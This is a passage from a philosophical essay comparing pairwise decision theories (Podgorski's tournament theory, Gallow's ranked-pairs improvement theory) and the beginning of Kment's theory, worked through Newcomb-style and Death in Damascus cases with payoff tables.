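Causal and evidential decision theory fit the template too. In the evidential version, X defeats Y when X has the higher evidential expected utility; the causal version uses causal expected utility instead. Since each theory gives every option a single number, the matches can't form a circle, and the options with the highest number defeat all the rest. Any sensible tournament solution then gives the same verdict as the original theory. Podgorski compares this to running a weightlifting competition as a series of duels, when you could just check how much each person lifts. Matches are worthwhile when an option's performance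 depends on its opponent, as it does with regret, because you regret doing one thing rather than some particular other thing.

### Four tournament solutions

Social choice theorists have studied tournament solutions for decades as ways of choosing a winner from majority votes, and Podgorski borrows four of them. They differ only when the defeat graph is complicated enough. Suppose five options have these results, with no ties:

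| Option | Defeats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | C, D |
| B | C, D, E | A |
| C | A, D | B, E |
| D | A, E | B, C |
| E | C | A, B, D |

The **top cycle** is the smallest set of options each of which defeats every option outside the set. Anything that defeats an option in the set must therefore be in the set too. B is in the set, A defeats B, C and D defeat A, and E defeats C. So all five options win, including E, which lost three of its four matches.

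The **uncovered set** is stricter. X *covers* Y when everything that defeats X also defeats Y, and either something defeats Y but not X, or X defeats something that Y doesn't. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. Here B covers E, because the only option that defeats B is A, which also defeats E, and B defeats D while E doesn't. Nothing covers the other options, so the winners are A, B, C and D. B defeats D, for example, but doesn't cover it, because A defeats B but not D.

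The **Banks set** is based on lists in which each option defeats all those after it and no other option can be added at any position. The first option in each such list is a winner. D is a winner because of the list D, A, E. B can't be added to that list because it defeats D but loses to A, and C can't be added because it defeats A but loses to E. E is not a winner, because it defeats only C, and B defeats both and can always be added in front. The Banks set is A, B, C and D, the same as the uncovered set, although the two can differ in larger tournaments.

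The **bipartisan set** contains the options that players name with some probability in the Nash equilibrium of a game. In this game, two players each name an option in secret, and a player whose option defeats the other's wins the round. In equilibrium, each player names A, B or C with a probability of one third. Against such an opponent, D wins only against A and E wins only against C, so both lose more often than they win. The winners here are therefore A, B and C.

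Podgorski does not argue for any of the four, but works with the top cycle because every plausible alternative picks its winners from inside it. An option outside the top cycle is therefore impermissible on all the alternatives as well. People usually think the top cycle permits too many options. In *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, Seedig (2014) describes a trade-off between choosing narrowly and choosing consistently across different situations, and favours the bipartisan set. In a six-option example of his, the top cycle has five members and the uncovered set has three. Seedig also notes that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real-world data, but those data come from voting, and decisions involving a predictor may not resemble elections.

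### Dicing with Death and the other verdicts

In Dicing with Death, suppose that Death is equally likely to be in either city if you buy the merchant's coin toss for 1. The conditional values are then:

| | Given that you stay | Given that you go | Given that you buy the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 | 500 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| Buy the toss | 499 | 499 | 499 |

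The coin's margin over staying is

M(coin, stay) = 499 − 500 + 499 − 0 = 498.

The coin's margin over going is the same, and staying and going tie. The coin therefore defeats both cities, so it is the only permissible option under any solution that respects the Condorcet principle. The first half of the sum, 499 − 500, is the small regret of a traveller who has paid for the toss and sees that picking a city would have given the same chance of escape without the fee. The second half is the much larger regret of a traveller who stays and almost certainly meets Death, but would have had an even chance of escape with the coin.

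By the same calculation, a coin with a fee of f is worth 500 − f, and its margin over either city is 500 − 2f. Tournament theory therefore recommends buying the coin at any fee below 250, which is a quarter of the value of survival and half of evidential theory's limit. If the merchant wants your arms instead of money, tournament theory recommends the trade only if losing them is less than a quarter as bad as dying.

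The Babylon cases need no new machinery. Their margins follow from the payoff tables already given:

| | Aleppo over Damascus | Aleppo over Babylon | Damascus over Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother in Babylon | 200 | 1200 | 2000 |
| Sister from Babylon | 200 | 600 | 2000 |
| Reunion in Babylon | 200 | 101 | 1 |

Aleppo always beats both alternatives, so you should stay. Babylon can't affect the match between the other two. The sum rule and the average benchmark both went wrong because a terrible third option could change how the other two compared.

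The verdict also doesn't change abruptly when an act goes from weakly dominated to nearly dominated, whereas it did when Wedgwood excluded weakly dominated acts. In the nearly dominated version of Reunion in Babylon, the tiny improvement shrinks Babylon's two defeats by 0.00000000001. Babylon could defeat Aleppo only if the outcome of going to Babylon when Death predicted it were worth more than 100.

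With two options, the match rule alone determines the verdict, so tournament decision theory agrees with Barnett's rule. Both recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, permit going to either city in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, and recommend staying when Aleppo is the better place to die. The theory meets every demand that Podgorski set for it, at least in the cases that prompted them.

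### No overall score

The Self-Esteem Theorem appeared to rule this out, but it covers only theories that give each option a score, and tournament theory doesn't. Tournament theory's matches satisfy the theorem's independence condition, because a third option doesn't affect the match between A and B unless it changes their conditional values. But the proof also requires that if A and C tie, they do equally well against B, which holds for scores but not for matches.

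Someone could reintroduce scores by giving each permissible option a 1 and each impermissible option a 0. The theory would then violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but so would every other theory. Suppose you ought to choose tea over coffee, so tea gets a 1 and coffee a 0. If cocoa becomes available and you ought to choose it over both, tea and coffee tie at 0, and nobody objects to that. But a third option shouldn't be able to change permissions in more troubling ways, so Podgorski looks for limits on the changes it can make.

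This also gives tournament theory a better answer than Barnett's to Gallow's complaint about cyclical preferences. Barnett says that you prefer the winner of each match. Podgorski doesn't have to say this, because he can treat the matches as steps in a procedure that determines which options are permissible.

### What the top cycle guarantees

*Tournament Decision Theory* lists a dozen facts about the top cycle and its effects on permissions. The facts about dominance use a slightly modified definition, on which X dominates Y if X has the higher conditional value whichever act you suppose you have chosen. An act that does better than another in every state always dominates it in this sense. An act that is never worse and sometimes better also dominates, provided you assign every state nonzero credence conditional on each act.

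If X dominates Y, then X defeats Y, because both halves of the margin are positive. Y can then be in the top cycle only if X is too, since Y would have to defeat X if X were outside it. So a dominated option is permissible only if the option that dominates it is also permissible, which means a dominated option is never required. An option that every other option dominates is never permissible, and an option that dominates every other is always required. Tournament decision theory therefore requires taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem.

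Podgorski also claims that adding an impermissible option never changes which options are permissible. Suppose you add Y and it falls outside the new top cycle. Every member of that cycle defeats every option outside it, so the same set already met this requirement before Y was added. If a smaller set had also met it then, that set's members would all belong to the new top cycle and would therefore defeat Y. The smaller set would still meet the requirement after Y was added, so the new top cycle wouldn't be the smallest set that does. The top cycles before and after must therefore be the same.

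Similar reasoning shows that an option in the top cycle stays there when a new option is added, unless the new option defeats every other option. A dominated option can't do that, because it loses to whatever dominates it. So adding a dominated option never makes a permissible option impermissible.

These guarantees rule out the worst results in the Babylon cases. The average benchmark forbade staying in Sister from Babylon once a dominated option was added, and it required choosing a dominated option in Reunion in Babylon. But the guarantees still allow adding a permissible option to make another option permissible that wasn't before.

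### Three Crates

Hare and Hedden devised a case in which this happens. A perfectly reliable demon has predicted which of three crates you will choose and filled them accordingly:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take crate A | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take crate B | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take crate C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hare and Hedden use the case against causal decision theory. As Podgorski reports their argument, a rational and self-aware follower of the theory won't choose an unratifiable option, though he adds that their actual principle is a little weaker. Given that you choose A, B looks better by 1, and given that you choose B, C looks better by 1. Given that you choose C, every crate is empty and nothing looks better. So C is the only option left, although anyone who chooses it gets nothing and anyone who chooses A gets 1000.

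The causal scores show how someone could be led to choose C. If a and b are your credences that you will choose A and B, then A scores 1000a, B scores 1001a and C scores b. If you start with equal credence in all three, B scores slightly higher than A, and both score far higher than C. As you become confident that you will choose B, the expected contents of B shrink. Once a is less than b/1001, C scores highest, and after you have settled on C you have no reason to change your mind. Evidential theory recommends A.

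In the tournament, each option wins one match:

| Match | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0 − 0 + 1001 − 1000 = 1 | B wins |
| C against B | 0 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | C wins |
| A against C | 1000 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1000 | A wins |

B defeats A, A defeats C and C defeats B, so the top cycle contains all three and you may choose any crate. Any other tournament solution would also permit all three. Renaming B as A, A as C and C as B leaves the defeat graph unchanged, so a rule that depends only on the graph and treats all options equally must permit all of them or none, and it has to permit at least one. Seedig makes a similar point about voting rules, which can't always pick a single winner if they treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally.

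Podgorski accepts the result. B beats A because it dominates A. C beats B because it is at least as good in the situations you would expect to be in after choosing either, and better in one of them. A beats C for the same kind of reason. No option is ahead of the others, so you might as well pick any. He agrees with Hare and Hedden that C isn't required, and thinks permitting all three is more sensible than requiring C. This is a defensible response to a puzzling case, but the theory would forbid A if A and B were the only crates, so adding C makes A permissible.

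### A third option beside Newcomb's boxes

This may not bother a two-boxer much. In Three Crates, B is better than A only if the demon predicted A, so B only weakly dominates A, and with a perfect demon it doesn't dominate A at all in Podgorski's modified sense. The case may also seem too contrived to test anyone's convictions. Published replies to tournament theory are hard to find, but a tougher test is easy to build from Newcomb's problem, and Podgorski doesn't consider it.

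Suppose the predictor also lets you leave both boxes and take $100,000 in cash. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. In thousands of dollars:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Predicted cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the cash | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Taking two boxes is better than taking one in every state, exactly as before, and defeats it by 2. The cash defeats two boxes by (100 − 1) + (100 − 1) = 198. But one box defeats the cash by 1000 − 100 + 0 − 100 = 800. The three options form a circle, so all three are permissible, including taking only one box. (The predictor needn't be infallible. If she is right 99% of the time and errs by filling the opaque box for 1% of those who take two boxes or the cash, the margins are 2, 178 and 800.)

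This is difficult for a two-boxer to accept. The case for taking both boxes was that the opaque box is already full or empty, and the other box adds $1,000 either way. An offer of cash that you turn down doesn't weaken that argument, so a two-boxer would say that if leaving the $1,000 behind was irrational before the offer, it is still irrational afterward.

A defender could answer that dominance is only a reason to prefer two boxes to one, and that the theory respects this preference in the match between them. Which options are permitted depends on all the matches, and two boxes loses to the cash, which loses to one box. This answer is consistent, but it changes what permission means. Someone can be permitted to take one box even though she knows that another available option would certainly have paid her more. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, that knowledge was enough to make taking one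 box impermissible.

The case also shows a limit to the guarantees. If the only options were taking two boxes and taking the cash, the theory would require taking the cash. Adding the dominated option of taking one box makes taking two boxes permissible as well. Podgorski's guarantee that a dominated option can't make a permissible option impermissible doesn't rule this out.

The theory could exclude dominated options. If it removed one-boxing before the tournament, the cash would be the only winner. Many two-boxers would welcome this result, since the cash is also the only ratifiable choice. But Podgorski criticised Wedgwood for an exclusion of this kind, and the same small changes to the case make it fail here. If one-boxers would also receive $1,010 when the predictor foresaw the cash, one-boxing is no longer dominated and the cycle returns. If the theory instead removed one-boxing after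 finding the top cycle, two-boxing and the cash would both be permissible. One-boxing would then be an impermissible option that affects which other options are permissible, and the top cycle was attractive because it guaranteed that this could not happen.

Another way to avoid the problem is the repair that Podgorski mentions in a footnote, on which two options tie whenever each is ratifiable against the other. One box and the cash then tie, while the cash still defeats two boxes and two boxes still defeats one box. The top cycle again contains all three options, but the uncovered set contains only the cash, since nothing defeats it. A two-boxer might welcome that result, but combining the repair with the uncovered set requires a choice in Three Crates that Hare and Hedden found implausible. There A and C tie, C defeats B, and B defeats A, so the uncovered set contains only C.

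### One defeat graph, two decisions

Podgorski says that a decisive counterexample to the tournament approach would be a pair of cases that share a defeat graph but about which our intuitions strongly differ. He gives no such pair, but two small changes to the Damascus cases seem to produce one.

In the first decision, Death never errs, and the traveller with friends and family in Aleppo can also choose the useless variant of staying described earlier, which is worth 0 instead of 1100 if Death is in Damascus. Staying defeats Damascus, Damascus defeats the variant, and staying ties with the variant. She should surely stay, just as she should without the variant, but the top cycle permits all three options, including riding through the desert to Damascus. If Death had a one-in-a-million chance of being in Damascus whether she stayed or chose the variant, staying would defeat the variant by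 0.0022 and would be the only permissible option.

The second decision again involves the traveller with no ties to Aleppo and the merchant who charges 1 for a coin toss. In the original case, Death was equally likely to be in either city given that you bought the coin, and the coin won easily. It would still win if the probability that he was in Aleppo were anywhere between 0.2% and 99.8%. But if Death always waits in Aleppo when he foresees a purchase, the coin defeats staying by 998, while going to Damascus defeats the coin by 0 − 499 + 1000 − 499 = 2. Staying and going still tie. Buying the coin gives an even chance of living, and going to Damascus means almost certain death, so anyone who found the coin compelling in the original case should find it compelling here.

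The two defeat graphs have the same shape:

| Place in the graph | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats the middle option, ties with the last | Stay in Aleppo | Go to Damascus |
| Middle option: loses to the first, defeats the last | Go to Damascus | Buy the coin |
| Loses to the middle option, ties with the first | Useless variant of staying | Stay in Aleppo |
| Intuitive choice | Stay in Aleppo | Buy the coin |

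The intuitive choice is the first option in one decision and the middle option in the other. No tournament solution that treats options alike can select the intuitive option in both decisions, because it depends only on the graph. The top cycle permits every option in both. The uncovered set selects the intuitive option in the first decision but requires going to Damascus in the second.

Podgorski could deny the intuition about the coin. A traveller who has decided to buy it knows that Death is in Aleppo, and she could save herself without paying by riding to Damascus. Lu's doubts about the original case apply here too. But this reply weakens much of the support that the theory gained from Dicing with Death, where a traveller who bought the coin would also judge another option slightly better. The alternative is to keep both intuitions and give up the restriction to defeat graphs, which show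 that Damascus defeats the coin but not that it does so by only 2.

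## Gallow's theory of improvement news

Two years before *Noûs* published *Tournament Decision Theory*, Gallow proposed a theory that makes the same pairwise comparisons but also considers the size of each win. He starts by objecting to both standard theories, because evidential decision theory counts all the news your act brings and causal decision theory counts none of it. He thinks you should consider one kind of news and ignore another.

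### Two kinds of news

When you choose an act, you can learn what the world has already provided, such as a million dollars behind a door, and how much your act improves on that. In Newcomb's problem, only the first kind of news depends on your choice. Learning that you will take both prizes is evidence that the million isn't there, but the second prize adds the same amount either way. In Death in Damascus, if you learn that you will go to Aleppo, you learn that Death is probably there, so going to Aleppo probably does less good than going to Damascus would. Gallow thinks causal theorists are wrong to ignore this news about the act itself.

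In any one state, X improves on Y by the utility of X minus the utility of Y. Whatever you would have had in that state under either act cancels out. Your present expectation of the improvement is

I(X,Y) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × [U(Sᵢ & X) − U(Sᵢ & Y)] = CEU(X) − CEU(Y)

When there are two acts, a causal decision theorist already chooses the one she expects to improve on the other. Gallow revises this by calculating each act's improvement on the supposition that you choose that act. The improvement is V_X(X) − V_X(Y) for X and V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X) for Y. The first minus the second is the pairwise margin M(X,Y), so Gallow agrees with Barnett when there are two acts. Evidential theorists also suppose that you choose each act, but they compare V_X(X) with V_Y(Y) directly.

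Gallow's main argument for the revision is that causal theory's instability in Death in Damascus is predictable. The traveller could have known beforehand that deciding on Aleppo would give her evidence that Death is there. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take such information into account before it recommends anything.

### Cake in Damascus

The same fault appears in decisions where nobody is trying to catch you. In Cake in Damascus, the fairy godmother's cake is probably in whichever city you choose. Choosing either city is therefore good news, but choosing Damascus is better news, by a margin of 6.

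On the causal theory, the answer depends on how likely you think you are to go to Aleppo when you begin deliberating. If a is that credence, Aleppo scores 5a + 1 and Damascus scores 9 − 5a:

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Score for Aleppo | Score for Damascus | Causal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Go to Damascus |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | Go to either |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Go to Aleppo |

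Following the advice makes you more confident that it was right. Someone who starts at 0.9 therefore settles on Aleppo and has a 60% chance of cake, while someone who starts at 0.5 settles on Damascus and has a 90% chance.

A causal theorist might defend this by treating your initial credence as a tickle that gives you evidence of where the cake is. Gallow answers that it need not be evidence of anything. Suppose you follow evidential theory, so you will go to Damascus whatever you initially expected. Your initial confidence in Aleppo is then unconnected to your eventual choice or the godmother's prediction. Yet if that confidence was 0.9, your trip to Damascus is irrational according to the causal theory.

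He also finds that causal theory conflicts with the principle that if you may do one thing now, and may do a second once you have done the first, then you may now do the first and then the second. A traveller at 0.9 may form the intention to go to Damascus, since this only gives her evidence about where she will go. Once she has that evidence, she may go there. But under causal theory she may not form the intention and then go. The principle does need a restriction, since you may open a sealed racing tip and then bet on the horse it names, but may not plan now to open it and back a particular horse. That restriction doesn't help the causal theorist, because the traveller knows in advance what forming the intention will teach her.

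### Ranking many acts

With three or more acts, Barnett's rule sometimes produces circular preferences, which Gallow rejects as irrational. His own example, Improvement Cycle, has three boxes, P, Q and R. If the predictor foresaw P, she put $50 in R. If she foresaw Q, she put $150 in P, and if she foresaw R, she put $100 in Q. The other boxes are empty. She is right 80% of the time, and her errors divide equally between the two other boxes. The conditional values in dollars are:

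| | Given that you take P | Given that you take Q | Given that you take R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Value of Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Value of R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

P beats Q by 15 − 10 + 120 − 10 = 115. Q beats R by 10 − 5 + 80 − 5 = 80. R beats P by 5 − 15 + 40 − 15 = 15.

Gallow treats each margin as a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of a preference but that stronger reasons can outweigh. You can't act on all three reasons without going in a circle, so he recommends acting on the strongest ones that fit together:

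1. For each pair of acts, write down a preference for the winner, or indifference if they tie.
2. Put the entries in order of their margins, with the largest first.
3. Work down the list and strike any entry that would complete a cycle with the entries you have kept above it.
4. Fill in what the remaining entries imply. If you prefer A to B and B to C, for example, you also prefer A to C.

Here you keep the preferences for P over Q and Q over R, and drop the preference for R over P. The ranking is P, then Q, then R, so you should take P. If you take P, you would still expect R to have been better by 25. But if you take Q, you would expect P to have been better by 110, and if you take R, you would expect Q to have been better by 75. Evidential theory gives the same ranking, with scores of 15, 10 and 5.

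The theory needs a further rule for equal margins. If the predictor always puts $100 in the box she fills, all three margins are 70, and you strike whichever preference you happened to write last. The six possible lists lead to three rankings, each with a different box at the top. Gallow doesn't want what is rational to depend on an arbitrary choice of list, so he considers every admissible way of breaking the ties and permits any act that ranks first under at least one of them, which here makes all three boxes permissible.

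A way of breaking ties is admissible if you could have reached it by consistently favouring some acts over others. If two acts beat a third by the same margin, you list the favoured act's win first, and if two acts lose to a third by the same margin, you list the favoured act's loss last. When two acts both tie with each of several others, you must list the same one of the two first each time. To rank the impermissible acts, you remove the permissible ones and run the procedure again on the rest, repeating until none are left.

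### From elections to acts

Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting rule, now usually called *ranked pairs*, that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Tideman's rule compares the candidates in pairs, lists the results from the largest majority to the smallest, and strikes any result that would complete a cycle with those above it. Gallow replaces the size of the majority with the pairwise margin. The analogy isn't perfect, because every voter can take part in every comparison, while the margin between two acts uses only the evidence you would have after choosing one or the other.

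Two of the properties that Gallow proves carry over from elections. An act that wins all its pairwise comparisons always ranks first. You could strike one of its wins only if a chain of other entries led back up to that act, which is impossible because no entry ranks another act above or level with it. For the same reason, an act that loses every comparison always ranks last. In Three Shells, the only ratifiable shell loses to both others, so Gallow's theory ranks it last, which he accepts.

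The second property concerns duplicate acts, which Gallow calls clones. Two acts are clones if they give you the same evidence about the states and have equal utility in every state. Clones tie with each other and have the same margin against every other act. He proves that his procedure always ranks clones equally, and that adding a clone never changes which of the existing acts are permissible.

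Causal decision theory can fail this test. Suppose there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and you begin with the same credence in taking each road. Your credence in going to Aleppo is then 5/6, which is above the threshold of 4/5 in Cake in Damascus, so the causal theory recommends every road to Aleppo over the road to Damascus. With one road to each city, it recommended Damascus. A causal theorist might object that a duplicate option should get the same credence as the original. Gallow replies with a case in which you begin with credence 5/11 in Aleppo and 6/11 in Damascus, so the theory recommends Damascus. If a second road to Aleppo also gets 5/11, only 1/11 is left for Damascus, and the theory recommends Aleppo instead.

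The top cycle, the tournament solution Podgorski uses, also has both properties. If an act wins all its matches, it is the top cycle's only member. A duplicate ties with its original and has the same results against every other act, so the top cycle includes both or neither. Gallow's theory and Podgorski's can therefore disagree only where the pairwise results contain a cycle or a tie.

### The Frustrator

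Spencer and Wells describe a case without a cycle in *Why Take Both Boxes?* You can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has divided $100 between the boxes. If she predicted that you would take one of the boxes, she put all the money in the other. If she predicted that you would take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells think you ought to take the envelope. On the causal theory you never should, because the two boxes' scores always add up to 100, so at least one box scores 50 or more.

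They describe a commuter in much the same position. She can take one of two highways or a ferry. She knows that one highway will be slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower, but she doesn't know which. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she chooses is probably the slow one.

In Gallow's version, the predictor is right 80% of the time. If she foresaw box A, she put $100 in B, and if she foresaw B, she put $100 in A. If she foresaw the third box, C, she put $40 in both A and B. Box C always holds $40. If you take A, it is worth $14 on average, while C is worth $40. If you take C, A would have been worth $42 on average. The margin of C over A is (40 − 14) + (40 − 42) = 24. C's margin over B is the same, and A and B tie. C wins both its comparisons, so you should take it. Tournament decision theory and evidential theory give the same answer.

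Gallow adds that if you always begin with equal credence in your options, causal theory ranks these boxes differently in pairs than it does all together. In a choice between A and C, A scores 28 and C scores 40. In a choice between B and C, B scores 28 and C again scores 40. But when all three boxes are available, A and B score about 46.7 each, and C ranks last.

A causal theorist could attribute the envelope's appeal to caution, since it is the only option with a guaranteed payment. She could then add risk aversion to her theory, or reject the intuition because she rejects such caution. Neither reply works for the next case.

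### The Semi-Frustrator

You may press a white button or a black button, with either hand, and you receive the contents of the box connected to the button you press. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box she thought you wouldn't choose and left the other empty, but she scanned only half of your brain. She is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand and 50% of the time about people who use their left. Pressing with your right hand earns an extra $5. These figures are from Spencer and Wells. In Gallow's version the hands are swapped and the predictor is always right about people who use one of them, but the structure is the same.

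Whichever box holds the money, pressing a button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with your left. Each left-handed press is therefore causally dominated. The conditional values are:

| | Given right hand on white | Given right hand on black | Given left hand on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand on white | 15 | 95 | 55 |
| Right hand on black | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| Left hand on white | 10 | 90 | 50 |
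| Left hand on black | 90 | 10 | 50 |

These values give two large wins and two small ones:

| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand on white | Right hand on black | 70 |
| Left hand on black | Right hand on white | 70 |
| Right hand on white | Left hand on white | 10 |
| Right hand on black | Left hand on black | 10 |

The wins form a cycle of all four acts, and two presses with the same hand are tied. Gallow's procedure keeps the two wins of 70. It can then keep only one of the wins of 10, because the second would complete the cycle. If it keeps the win of right over left on black, left on white ranks first. If it keeps the win of right over left on white, left on black ranks first. Either win may be kept, so the theory permits both left-handed presses, which are dominated, and forbids both right-handed presses, which are undominated.

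Spencer and Wells reach the same verdict by another route and offer the case as a counterexample to the principle that you may never choose a causally dominated act. They expect resistance, since game theory textbooks teach the principle and many decision theorists regard it as sacrosanct. A two-boxer who uses the principle to justify taking both boxes seems bound to apply it here too. It doesn't seem enough to reply that people who use their left hand get richer on average, because people who take one box do as well.

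They reply in part that an agent has stable access to causal expected utility in Newcomb's problem but not here. They also point out that one-boxers get rich because they nearly always choose in rooms with a million dollars in them. In the Semi-Frustrator, pressing the correct button with the right hand pays $105 in every room, so better rooms can't explain why people who use their left hand make more money. This separates the two cases, but it doesn't quite justify using the left hand. The best act in every room is still to press with the right hand. People who use their right hand usually do badly because they press the wrong button, and a causalist can say that their choice of hand wasn't the mistake.

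Gallow urges caution about intuitions in such cases but is inclined to agree that the left hand is better. He thinks you always have a reason to prefer a dominating act to the act it dominates, and that you can nearly always act on that reason. In the Semi-Frustrator, however, you have a similar reason against the dominating acts. In his version, if you choose one of them, you can be certain that another act would have done more good.

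Gallow compares this to a choice in which God will give you as many days in heaven as the number you name. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better, so every option is dominated, yet surely some option is permissible. He argues that if the same objection applies to every option, it can't rule any of them out.

A causalist can answer that the acts in the Semi-Frustrator aren't all open to the same objections. In the heaven case, every number is dominated, but here two acts are undominated. Spencer and Wells quote a form of the dominance principle from Pettigrew that allows for this difference. It forbids an act only if some alternative is sure to be better and nothing is sure to be better than that alternative. It therefore forbids no number in the heaven case but still forbids using your left hand. The right-handed presses are objectionable only because they are unratifiable,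 while the left-handed presses are both unratifiable and dominated.

Gallow's case therefore depends on how large the defects are. Someone who uses her left hand gives up a certain $5, while someone who uses her right hand can expect the other button to be worth $80 more. Two-boxers have usually treated dominance as decisive however small the sure gain, and anyone who does so will reject his theory.

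### Keeping or discarding the size of the wins

Gallow wrote before Podgorski and compares his theory with others, but the margins are enough to show where the two differ. Gallow never permits an act outside the top cycle. Every member of the top cycle defeats every act outside it, so his procedure never strikes those wins. Inside a cycle, he uses the sizes of the wins to choose among acts that the top cycle treats alike. (The comparisons that follow are calculations from the two rules, not results from either article.)

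In Improvement Cycle, each box wins one match and loses one, so tournament theory permits all three. That includes Q, which is worth $10 on average, even though you would expect P to hold $120 if you took Q. In the Semi-Frustrator, the theory permits all four presses. The defeat graph is a ring in which each act defeats the next and ties with the one opposite. Moving every act one place around the ring leaves the graph unchanged, so any solution that treats options alike, not just the top cycle, must permit all four.

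This is awkward for Podgorski, who would count it as decisive against his approach if two cases shared a defeat graph but produced strongly different intuitions. The Semi-Frustrator can serve as both cases. Left on white has the same place in the ring as right on black, yet Spencer and Wells permit the first and forbid the second. Causalists who insist on dominance disagree with them about which hand to use, but they also think the hand matters. Podgorski could reply that this disagreement suggests there is no firm intuition for his theory to match. That reply is reasonable while the bonus is $5, because there are real advantages on both sides.

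Permitting all four presses is less convincing if the bonus is zero. Pressing with your right hand then gives the predictor a 90% chance of catching you and gains you nothing, but the top cycle still permits it because pressing the same button with either hand is a tie. The uncovered set, a stricter tournament solution, permits only the left hand. If the bonus is one cent, the presses form a ring again and the uncovered set also permits all four. Podgorski criticised Wedgwood's theory for a similar jump. On Gallow's theory, you should use your left hand if the bonus is below $20 and your right if it is above $20. At exactly $20, all four margins are 40 and every press is permissible.

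Considering the sizes of the wins doesn't always favor two-boxing, though. When the predictor also offered $100,000 in cash beside Newcomb's boxes, two boxes beat one box by $2,000, the cash beat two boxes by $198,000, and one box beat the cash by $800,000. Tournament theory permitted all three options. Gallow's procedure discards the smallest win, the one that dominance supports, and ranks one box first, the cash second and two boxes last. So it requires you to take one box and leave $1,000 behind, although Gallow thinks that taking both prizes in the ordinary problem is an easy decision.

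His defence of dominated acts is also weaker here. Someone who takes the cash can be practically certain that the opaque box is empty and that no other option would have paid more. Taking one box beats taking the cash only because someone who takes one box would lose so much by taking the cash instead.

The example also shows that Gallow's theory violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle he calls very plausible in his later article on causal theory. With only the two original options, you must take both boxes. Once the cash is added, you must take the other original option instead, even though the cash itself is impermissible. Podgorski singled out this kind of reversal as especially bad when the sum rule produced it in Brother in Babylon. The top cycle can't produce it, since adding an impermissible option never changes what it permits. Gallow's theory also produces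 a reversal in Improvement Cycle. If only boxes P and R are available, you must take R, but if Q is available too, you must take P.

Very small differences in payoffs can also change the theory's verdict. In Three Crates, A beats C by 1000, B beats A by 1, and C beats B by 1. The two small wins are equal, so Gallow's theory permits A and B and forbids C, which seems better than permitting all three. But suppose that B would hold 1002 instead of 1001 if the demon had predicted A. B now beats A by 2, so the theory discards C's win over B and requires B, even though someone who takes B gets nothing and someone who takes A gets 1000.

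Using the sizes of the defeats gives the intuitive answer in only one of the two Damascus decisions that shared a defeat graph. In the first, the traveller could also choose a useless variant of staying in Aleppo. Going to Damascus beats the variant by 900, staying beats going to Damascus by 200, and staying ties with the variant. Gallow's procedure keeps both wins and discards the tie, so she should stay, which is the intuitive answer. In the second, Death always waits in Aleppo if he foresees that she will buy the coin. Buying the coin beats staying by 998, going to Damascus beats buying the coin by 2, and going to Damascus ties with staying. The procedure again keeps both wins and discards the tie, so she must go to Damascus and almost certainly die, even though the coin would give her an even chance of living.

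The margin of 2 doesn't help her, because Gallow uses the sizes of the margins only to decide which entries to strike. Adding up each act's margins, with losses counted as negative, would favour the coin, which totals 996, against 2 for going and −998 for staying. But in the first decision the same method would send the traveller who has friends and family in Aleppo into the desert, since Damascus totals 700 and staying 200.

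## Kment's theory: holding fixed what the decision does not affect

The pairwise theories respond to decisions in which settling on one act makes another look better. Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (2023) instead addresses cases in which you believe that the past and the laws of nature already determine what you will do. Kment thinks that these cases, which he takes from Ahmed, support evidential decision theory and that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory. He wants a theory that gets both right. He doesn't claim to solve Egan's cases or those of Spencer and Wells, which he thinks reveal other faults in the causal theory.

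### Betting on the past

According to determinism, the state of the universe at any one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that ever happens. Suppose you are certain of determinism and must decide whether to raise your arm. Either choice counts as a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws necessitate that you don't raise it. Kment uses these payoffs, in dollars:

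| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise it | 1 | −10 |

You can't change the past or the laws, so a causal theorist treats P as fixed, like the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. If p is your credence in P, raising your arm scores 11p − 1 and not raising it scores 11p − 10, so raising it always scores 9 more. But P is true exactly when you don't raise your arm, so you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and to win $1 if you don't. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2013), Ahmed concludes that the case refutes the causal theory. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara describes a simpler bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it and costs $1 if they don't. He says accepting it is like accepting free money.

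On the pairwise theories, as on the causal theory, you should raise your arm. Given that you raise it, raising it is worth −1 and not raising it −10. Given that you don't, raising it is worth 10 and not raising it 1. The margin of raising over not raising is therefore −1 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 18. Kment says in a footnote that Wedgwood's benchmark theory gets Ahmed's cases right. But if the states are P and its negation, you should raise your arm on that theory too, since raising it scores 4.5 and not raising it −4.5. Kment's claim seems to require a different choice of states.

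Some causal theorists accept this result. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that raising the arm looks like the better choice to him. The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so anyone who would take both boxes in that problem has some reason to agree with him.

### Betting on the laws

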